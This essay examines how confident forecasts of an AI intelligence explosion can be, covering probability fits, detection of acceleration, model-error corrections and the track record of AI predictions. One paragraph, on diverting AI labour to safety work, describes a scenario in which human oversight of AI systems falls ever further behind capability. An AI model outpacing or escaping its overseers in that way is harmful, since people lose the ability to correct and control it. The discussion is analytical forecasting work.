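Li and colleagues fit a log-normal distribution, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, to the computer-vision interval from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. The fitted distribution gives a 74.3% chance that r exceeds 1. They leave out random waits and keep β and g fixed. If r exceeds 1, the median date is 17.3 months away, but 15% of the dates are more than five years away and 7% are more than ten.

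The singularity comes within five years in 63% of all cases, later in 11%, and never in 26%. The median of 17.3 months leaves out the cases where it never comes. If we count "never" as later than any date, the median rises to about 27 months. The usual 80% interval, from the 10th to the 90th percentile, would begin at about seven months and have no upper limit.

The average date is infinite even among the cases where r is above 1 and the singularity is certain to come, because r can be arbitrarily close to 1. Halving its distance from 1 doubles the wait and halves the probability that r is that close. Waits of 10 to 20 years add about six months to the average. Waits of 20 to 40 years are half as likely and twice as long, so they add another six months, and so do waits of 40 to 80 years, 80 to 160 years and so on without end.

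With β and g fixed, any smooth probability distribution for r that includes values just above 1 has the same effect as the log-normal curve. This is easy to miss in a simulation, because the average of 10,000 runs is always finite. But another 10,000 runs might give a very different average, because a single draw of r very close to 1 can outweigh thousands of ordinary ones. The median is much more stable, though the modeler also needs to report how many runs have no date.

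The choice of interval matters at least as much as the arithmetic. With Ho and Whitfill's interval for language models, the same calculation gives a 97% chance that r exceeds 1, and with their interval for reinforcement learning it gives 51%. The second figure is rougher because a log-normal curve fits the reinforcement-learning estimate poorly. Li and colleagues say that their calculation does not validate the interval it starts from, and 74.3% is far too precise a probability when other intervals give 51% and 97%.

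### Telling acceleration from steady growth

If the date is this uncertain in advance, it would help to recognise an intelligence explosion soon after it starts. Chan and colleagues want governments to collect data from AI companies that would show when one has started, though they admit that the term is hard to define precisely. Li and colleagues ask how soon anyone could recognise one under ideal conditions.

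Their observer sees every idea and exactly when it arrives. She knows how fast ideas came at the start, and she has to decide whether they keep arriving at that average rate, which gives steady exponential growth, or whether each idea raises the rate by a known percentage. She decides once, after a number of ideas fixed in advance, and wants at most a 5% chance of error in either case. The table shows what she needs if growth is accelerating, with ε at 0.39.

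| Gain from each idea | Ideas needed | Average time until decision | Average time left | Share of the initial expected time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months | 60% |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months | 33% |
| Twofold | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months | 9% |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 months | 8 days | 1% |

One short wait between ideas is very weak evidence, because the random variation in a wait is as large as its average. The observer needs a series of waits that gets shorter overall. If the ideas are small, she can collect such a series before much has changed. The 130 ideas in the first row raise efficiency less than fourfold and speed up progress by about two-thirds. If each idea doubles efficiency, she needs only nine, but by then efficiency has risen 512-fold and progress is 11 times as fast. The middle 90% of possible values for the time left in that row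 runs from less than a month to 2.8 months.

For small ideas, the number needed is close to

3.2/ℓ^(2/3), where ℓ = ε × log(1 + h)

Here log is the natural logarithm, h is the gain from each idea (0.01 for 1%), and ℓ is roughly the fraction by which each idea speeds up the next. The power of two-thirds arises because the evidence grows with the cube of the number of ideas. Later waits differ more from the steady case, so each new wait adds more evidence than the last. If ℓ is an eighth as large, the observer needs four times as many ideas, but the logarithm of the total speed-up by the time she decides is about half as large.

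Real observers are worse off. Li and colleagues expect, but haven't proved, that an observer who doesn't know the starting rate would need about 1.6 times as many small ideas. If she doesn't know how strong the acceleration might be, no fixed number of ideas is enough to rule out a very weak acceleration. Checking after every idea instead of once would also produce more false alarms, and the table assumes she knows when the acceleration began.

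Deciding what to count is also hard. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an internal model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. Someone tracking ideas could have recorded 722, 719 or 372, and none of those numbers measures how much the work helped AI research.

Ho and colleagues tested a more practical method, which looks for a bend in a combined score like Epoch's Capabilities Index. In simulated data with moderate noise, it detected a sudden doubling of the pace of progress within two to three months. But when they simulated progress with no acceleration, the method reported one 38% of the time on average. If one period in ten contained an acceleration and the method caught every one, fewer than a quarter of its detections would be correct. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend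 using it to prompt further investigation. In the real data, the method estimated the April 2024 speed-up at 1.95-fold, just short of their twofold threshold.

On Li and colleagues' smooth curve, the pace doubles halfway to the singularity, or after about eight months in the 16.7-month case. An alarm three months later would leave about five months. The warning may be shorter still, because the curve speeds up gradually, and a gradual change is harder to spot than the sudden break in the simulations.

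### If the equation is wrong

All these ranges assume that the growth equation is right. In Li and colleagues' model, ideas are independent of one another, so one discovery never brings a cluster of others. Ideas also always help, so no improvement turns out to be a mistake and no failed project sets research back. The exponent stays constant however far software advances. The preprint shows that if progress instead levels off near physical limits, random timing can't produce a singularity.

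Companies could also delay or prevent the singularity by moving part of their AI workforce from improving AI to other work, such as safety research. If they move a constant half, the wait grows 2.6-fold, to about 44 months. If the share instead rises with capability, to 47% when AI is ten times as capable as today and 85% when it is a thousand times as capable, growth becomes exponential and there is no singularity. Even then, people might be unable to supervise the systems. In one of the preprint's examples, capability grows exponentially and almost the whole workforce ends up working on oversight, but oversight still falls further behind because progress in oversight research gets harder too quickly.

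A different curve may also fit the same record. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's time horizons and found that the point of fastest growth had already passed. METR's estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview are hard to reconcile with a slowdown that had already begun, but someone could fit another S-shaped curve with a later turning point. Ge and colleagues wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, not to make their own forecast, and their argument doesn't depend on the turning point being right.

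A small change to the equation can matter just as much. Suppose each improvement takes three months to reach the AI systems doing the research. Li and colleagues prove, in line with Ord's theorem on generation times, that any fixed delay of this kind prevents a singularity, however large r is. With r at 1.386 and a three-month delay, growth eventually becomes double-exponential, and the number of digits in A doubles about every six months.

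To compare the two versions, a forecaster needs a milestone that both can reach, such as a thousandfold rise in software efficiency. Without the delay, that rise takes 15.5 months. With the delay, if the research workforce starts out at a constant size, it takes about 33 months, and efficiency has risen only about tenfold by the date when the original equation becomes infinite. With steady doubling every 4.5 months, it would take 45 months. The three-month delay thus moves the milestone back by about a year and a half, to a date well outside the range of 15.5 to 17.9 months that the model gives for the singularity when ideas are small.

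## Judging how much confidence a precise forecast deserves

A narrow range of dates can therefore be badly wrong because the equation leaves out one delay. Forecasters can stop publishing exact dates and probabilities, or keep them and correct for the chance that the model is wrong. Economists, intelligence analysts and climate scientists have faced the same choice, and some have tested it.

### Exact numbers from weak assumptions

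The economist Charles Manski uses the term "incredible certitude" for exact predictions whose assumptions are too weak to support them. One of his main examples is the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates how proposed US laws would change the federal deficit. In March 2017 it estimated that a health-care bill would reduce deficits by $337 billion over ten years. It admitted that the responses of states, insurers, employers and patients were hard to predict, but gave no range. In *The Lure of Incredible Certitude* (2018), Manski cites another economist's view that an honest estimate for a tax change could often be half or twice the published one.

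*Policy analysis with incredible certitude* (Manski, 2011) names six practices that lead to unwarranted certainty, and several appear in singularity forecasts. "Duelling certitudes" are contradictory predictions from different assumptions, such as Kurzweil's accelerating curve and Modis's slowing one, both drawn through the same milestones. "Wishful extrapolation" extends a trend on untenable assumptions, as the 1960 population forecast did. Manski also describes researchers who can't estimate the quantity people care about, so they report a precise figure for a different one. This does no harm unless readers confuse the two. METR's time horizon carries that risk because readers want to know how much AI speeds up research, while the horizon measures the length of tasks that can be scored automatically.

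Economists often defend exact figures by saying that clients and legislators demand them. Manski finds that people differ widely in how they handle uncertainty, contrary to some economists' claim that the public can't cope with it. A single number simplifies decisions, but it may make them worse if it is wrong.

People can also trust a figure too much because it is exact. The Association for Psychological Science's *New Research From Psychological Science* summarises an experiment in which people guessing prices could choose audience members to help them, and tended to choose those whose earlier suggestions had been more precise. Precise numbers also anchor people's estimates more strongly. According to *My Goal Is to Lose 2.923 kg!*, one explanation is that people who start from a price of €5,124 adjust it in smaller steps than people who start from €5,100. If dates work like prices, a reader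 who distrusts "2047" will still settle on a year fairly close to it.

The evidence on whether precision makes an estimate more believable is mixed. *Risk Estimates From an Online Risk Calculator Are More Believable* reports that people found health risks less believable when the figures had more decimal places. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* describes a principle that could explain the mixed results. An estimate should be only as precise as the uncertainty of the outcome allows, and a speaker who gives an exact figure for something that can't be calculated loses credibility. But readers can apply this principle only if they can tell what can be calculated, and a page of equations makes that harder.

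An error range that covers only uncertainty in the inputs, as the one on the 1960 forecast did, doesn't solve the problem. Ranges that people choose by judgment are also probably too narrow. The experiment in *A Behavioral Demonstration of Overconfidence in Judgment* penalized misses in one direction more than the other, and people adjusted their estimates too little given how much they actually knew.

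### What rounding costs a good forecaster

Vague words can also mislead. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately agreed that a group of Cuban exiles had about a 30% chance of overthrowing Fidel Castro. They wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean the odds were good. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, begin with this story and then measure how much accuracy forecasts lose when they are this vague.

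Friedman and colleagues used data from forecasting tournaments held between 2011 and 2015, in which 1,832 people made 888,328 forecasts on 380 questions about world politics. A typical question was whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date. They scored each forecast with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). They then moved each forecast to the midpoint of a wider band and scored it again. Dividing the probability scale into two bands corresponds to using phrases such as "we judge", three bands to low, moderate and high confidence, and seven to a scale from "remote" to "almost certain". The table shows how much the error grew on average.

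| Forecasters | Seven bands | Three bands | Two bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained individuals | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained groups | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters (top 2% each year) | 40.4% | 236% | 562% |

The superforecasters' percentages are large partly because their original errors were small. If an event happens after a forecast of 98%, the squared error is 0.0004. Rounding the forecast to 93%, the midpoint of the top band of seven, raises the error to 0.005, about 13 times as much, though both forecasts were good. The medians are lower, at 10%, 55% and 142%, but they still show a real loss of accuracy.

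These results support moderately precise numbers. By a deliberately cautious test, the average superforecaster could reliably use about 11 probability bands, each about nine percentage points wide. That is enough to distinguish 60% from 70%, but it doesn't justify the last digit of a figure such as 74.3%. Precision mattered most near 0% and 100%. Rounding to seven bands raised the superforecasters' error by 86% in the outermost bands and by only 1.8% in the middle one. Most published probabilities of an intelligence explosion are well away from either extreme, where rounding adds little error. *Psychological AI* also cites evidence that people remember rounded figures more accurately.

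### From many short questions to one long one

The average forecast in the tournaments was made 76 days before its question was resolved. Friedman and colleagues point out that they can't tell from their data whether precision helps on questions that take several years to resolve.

The number of questions is as much of an obstacle as the time, because a first intelligence explosion would provide only one answer. Suppose one forecaster always says 45%, which is correct, and another always says 50%. Their Brier scores would differ by only 0.0025 on average, while chance moves the difference on any single question by about 0.05. The better forecaster's lead would reach twice its standard error only after around 1,600 independent questions, or about 400 if the forecasts were 45% and 55%.

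John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes doubted that unique events have usable probabilities. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, note the reply that all events are unique in some way, and that how unique they are depends on what one compares them with. A forecaster can compare an election with earlier elections, but for an intelligence explosion the forecaster could use past technologies, past economic accelerations or past forecasts about AI, and each would give a different starting probability.

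The method used in forecasting tournaments works better for the intermediate steps toward a singularity than for the singularity itself. A forecaster can give probabilities for next year's time horizons, spending and research speed-ups, then check them against the results. The AI Futures Project learned this way that its August model needed changing. A forecast that progress "might accelerate" would have been too vague to show this. Still, a forecaster could predict every benchmark correctly and be wrong about whether research returns are high enough for an intelligence explosion.

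Some decisions can't wait for a better record. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that doing nothing about a possible disaster is also a choice, so decision-makers must work with rough and contested expert probabilities. This is a good reason to state a number, but it doesn't make the number more reliable.

### Correcting for a model that may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to use a model's probability without fully believing the model. If a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that is the chance if the report's argument is sound. With X for the event and A for "the argument is sound",

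P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A)

In an example from Ord and colleagues, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose the report's argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening if it is. The total chance is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found errors in about 11% of the statistical results.

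Roodman's fitted model implied a 1 in 10⁶⁹ chance that no economic explosion ever happens. If we allow even a 1 in 1,000 chance that his equation is wrong, and a 50% chance of no explosion in that case, the figure rises to about 1 in 2,000.

Ord and colleagues apply the correction mainly to extreme probabilities, because a small chance of error hardly changes a figure such as 10%. Models of an intelligence explosion have a much larger chance of being wrong, so the correction matters for ordinary probabilities too. Suppose a model gives a 90% chance of an explosion by some date. A reader thinks there is a 40% chance that the model's structure is right, and would otherwise put the probability at 15%. Her corrected figure is

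0.90 × 0.40 + 0.15 × 0.60 = 0.36 + 0.09 = 0.45

The model supplied the 90%, but the reader supplied the other two numbers. The table shows what happens if she changes them.

| Trust in the structure | Otherwise 5% | Otherwise 15% | Otherwise 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 30% | 58% |
| 40% | 39% | 45% | 66% |
| 80% | 73% | 75% | 82% |

Refining the model so that it gives 92% instead of 90% would change the answer by less than one point, whereas raising trust in the model's structure from 40% to 50% would change it by 7.5 points.

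Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, model and calculations to make the trust figure less arbitrary. For an intelligence explosion, the theory might be that research effort produces ideas that gradually get harder to find. The model adds that AI does all the research on a fixed amount of computing, and the calculations are the code and arithmetic. If a reader gives the theory a 70% chance of being adequate, the model 60% if the theory is adequate, and the calculations 95%, trust in the whole argument is the product, about 40%. "Adequate" means accurate enough for the question at hand, so the same equation could deserve 70% trust on whether progress will speed up but 10% on the year in which progress becomes infinite.

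The 15% is harder to justify. It should be the probability the reader would assign on learning that the model was wrong, which may differ from the one she assigned before she saw it. If she would rather not guess, she can let it range from 0% to 100%, which puts the answer between 36% and 96%. Manski recommends a similar approach in general, starting with what follows from assumptions weak enough to be credible and then showing what stronger ones add. Here, the strongest assumption is the 15%, which narrows that 60-point range to a single figure.

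A second model helps if it is independent of the first. If two independent models each have a 60% chance of being wrong, there is a 36% chance that both are wrong. But if both depend on the same time horizons or the same estimate of research returns, one error can make both wrong, and the chance of that is closer to 60%.

The correction moves the model's figure toward whatever the reader would otherwise believe, which may be higher or lower, so it doesn't systematically favour later dates. For example, the AI Futures Project's model gave a less than 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. If a reader in August had given the model 40% weight and would otherwise have put the chance at 30%, her corrected figure would have been about 20%.

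Widening a forecast's range adds earlier dates as well as later ones. Suppose a forecast follows a bell curve centred ten years from now. With a standard deviation of two years, the chance that the event comes within five years is under 1%. With a standard deviation of five years, it is 16%. A critic who shows that a forecast is too precise therefore needs separate evidence, such as a bottleneck that the model leaves out, to argue that the event will come later.

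### Ways to report confidence

Manski suggests that the budget office publish a low and a high estimate for each bill. A forecaster could likewise report a range of probabilities, but the range alone may mislead. Friedman and colleagues observe that if a probability is equally likely to be anywhere in a range, its expected value is the midpoint. The midpoint between 36% and 96% is 66%, well above the reader's central estimate of 45%. She would do better to publish that estimate and her reason for it along with the range.

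Presenting several models side by side shows structural uncertainty more directly. If Li and colleagues' equation appears both with and without the three-month delay, a reader can see that the delay accounts for the difference between the two dates. The number of models supporting each date means little, though, because modelers often reuse one another's data and equations.

Manski praises the attention to uncertainty in the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which use separate scales for likelihood and confidence. On the likelihood scale, "likely" means a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. The confidence scale runs from very low to very high and depends on the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. On these scales, the 90% in the worked example would be "very likely" with low confidence. This separates the model's result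 from doubts about the model, but readers have to combine the two themselves, and one might arrive at 45% and another at 80%.

People also confuse the scales for probability and confidence. Friedman and colleagues describe a 2017 US intelligence report on Russian interference in the 2016 presidential election. Its glossary defined fourteen terms for probability, but its key judgments used none of them and gave only levels of confidence.

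The philosophers of science Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz designed NUSAP (numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree) to describe where a number comes from. The assessment is a judgment of how reliable the number is, and the pedigree is a grade for its origins. A common version of the pedigree scale gives 4 for large samples of direct measurements, 3 for small samples or historical data, 2 for derived figures, 1 for educated guesses and 0 for crude speculation. The table gives illustrative grades on that scale for four numbers from singularity forecasts.

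| Numeral | Unit | Spread | Pedigree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | Months for the price of a transistor to halve | Typical yearly shock of 0.24 on a log scale | 3: historical prices |
| 12 | Hours of human work that Claude Opus 4.6 completes half the time | 5 to 66 | 2: partly estimated human times |
| 1.386 | Doublings of software efficiency per doubling of research input | 0.727 to 2.094 | 2: derived from average growth rates |
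| 20 | Factor by which AI would speed up programmers once coding is automated | 32 in the full model | 1: judgment |

The number with the most digits does not have the highest pedigree grade. A modeler can also use the grades to decide where to look for better evidence, especially if the forecast date depends heavily on a number graded 1. But NUSAP has no rule for turning grades into a probability, so it can't replace the correction.

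None of these methods helps if readers overlook the caveat. *Paper summary*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes surveys in which people perceived more uncertainty when told about it in words than when given a numerical range. The European Food Safety Authority expects some of its experts to worry that admitting uncertainty will undermine public trust. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* reports that the evidence is mixed, and that admitting uncertainty increased confidence in some studies.

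### Forecasts that were too early and too late

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala published a study of 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, the earliest from 1950. More than a third gave a date 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' predictions were much like those of non-experts, and also like older predictions that had already failed. This is a good reason to distrust a claim that human-level AI is 20 years away when nothing else supports it, though the claim could still turn out to be right.

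The results of expert surveys depend heavily on how the questions are worded. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about every occupation instead, the date was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the 69-year gap can't reflect a difference in the technology alone. A survey the year before had given 2060 instead of 2047 for the question about tasks.

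Forecasts from a single model can also differ widely, as Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians did in August 2026. Current forecasts differ partly because forecasters disagree about how fast AI will improve, and partly because they are predicting different events. For example, Zvi's forecast is for a superhuman AI researcher, while Ord's is for an intelligence explosion.

Experts have also predicted much slower AI progress than occurred. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of AI scores on MATH, a set of competition problems. The forecasters expected about 13% by mid-2022, and the score was 50%. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced gold-medal results in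 July 2025. The forecasting skill that made precise predictions valuable in world politics evidently didn't guarantee good predictions about AI.

Early forecasts of human-level AI tended to predict it too soon, but AI has often reached test scores earlier than recent forecasts predicted. A forecaster can't correct both errors by moving every date in the same direction. AI may pass well-defined tests quickly and still lack abilities that nobody has written a test for.

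### Evidence that both sides expect

More data can settle a disagreement only if the two sides predict different results. In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University held a workshop on automated AI research, with participants from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that new data might not resolve the participants' disagreements.

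People with strong views mostly expected either rapid progress to very advanced AI or slower progress and an early plateau, and each group could explain away contrary evidence. If AI struggles to use a mouse and keyboard, those who expect slow progress blame a lack of general intelligence, while those who expect fast progress blame poor software tools that engineers will soon fix. If AI takes over a growing share of research tasks, those who expect fast progress think automating these tasks will help automate the rest, while those who expect slow progress think these were the easy ones.

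Toner and colleagues also describe an "expanding pie", in which people keep finding that further progress needs new kinds of work that AI can't yet do. Automation could then rise steadily, and progress could be very fast, without people ever becoming unnecessary. A graph of the share of existing tasks that AI performs wouldn't show the new tasks.

Suppose a reader thinks two competing views are equally likely. If one gives an 80% chance that AI will write nearly all of a company's code next year and the other gives 60%, seeing it happen raises her confidence in the first view only from 50% to 57%. But if one view gives a 70% chance that research will then run at least twice as fast without extra computing, and the other gives 10%, seeing that happen would raise her confidence in the view that gave 70% from 50% to 88%. This works only if both sides state their probabilities before the result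 is known.

METR's later study of Anthropic came close to such a test, but METR and some economists still disagree about what caused the speed-up. Such data may also become harder to get. In August and September 2025, interviewers questioned 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities, and 17 of them expected companies or governments to increasingly keep their most capable coding and research systems for internal use. Twenty named automating AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The researchers broadly agreed that AI would move from assisting with code to developing AI, but they disagreed about what would follow, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth. Company researchers see more of the evidence, but they may also have more reason to believe in their own work, and the interviews can't show which explains the difference.

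### Nine questions for a singularity graph

A reader can check a graph or a forecast by asking one question at each step of the modelling:

1. **The event:** What would an observer see on the predicted date, apart from a quantity becoming infinite in the model?
2. **The data:** Which points did someone measure, and which came from estimates that already assume the theory?
3. **The curve:** What date does another curve give if it fits the same points about equally well?
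4. **The threshold:** How far does the date move if the threshold is ten times higher? On an exponential, the answer is 3.3 doubling times.
5. **The feedback:** What shows that AI caused the acceleration, and not more money, chips or people?
6. **The returns:** Does the range for the returns ratio include values on both sides of 1?
7. **The limits:** What is the shortest time one round of improvement can take, and which inputs stay fixed?
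8. **The simulation:** Which input moves the date most, and did anyone measure it?
9. **The confidence:** What does the stated range leave out, and what would the probability be if the model were wrong?
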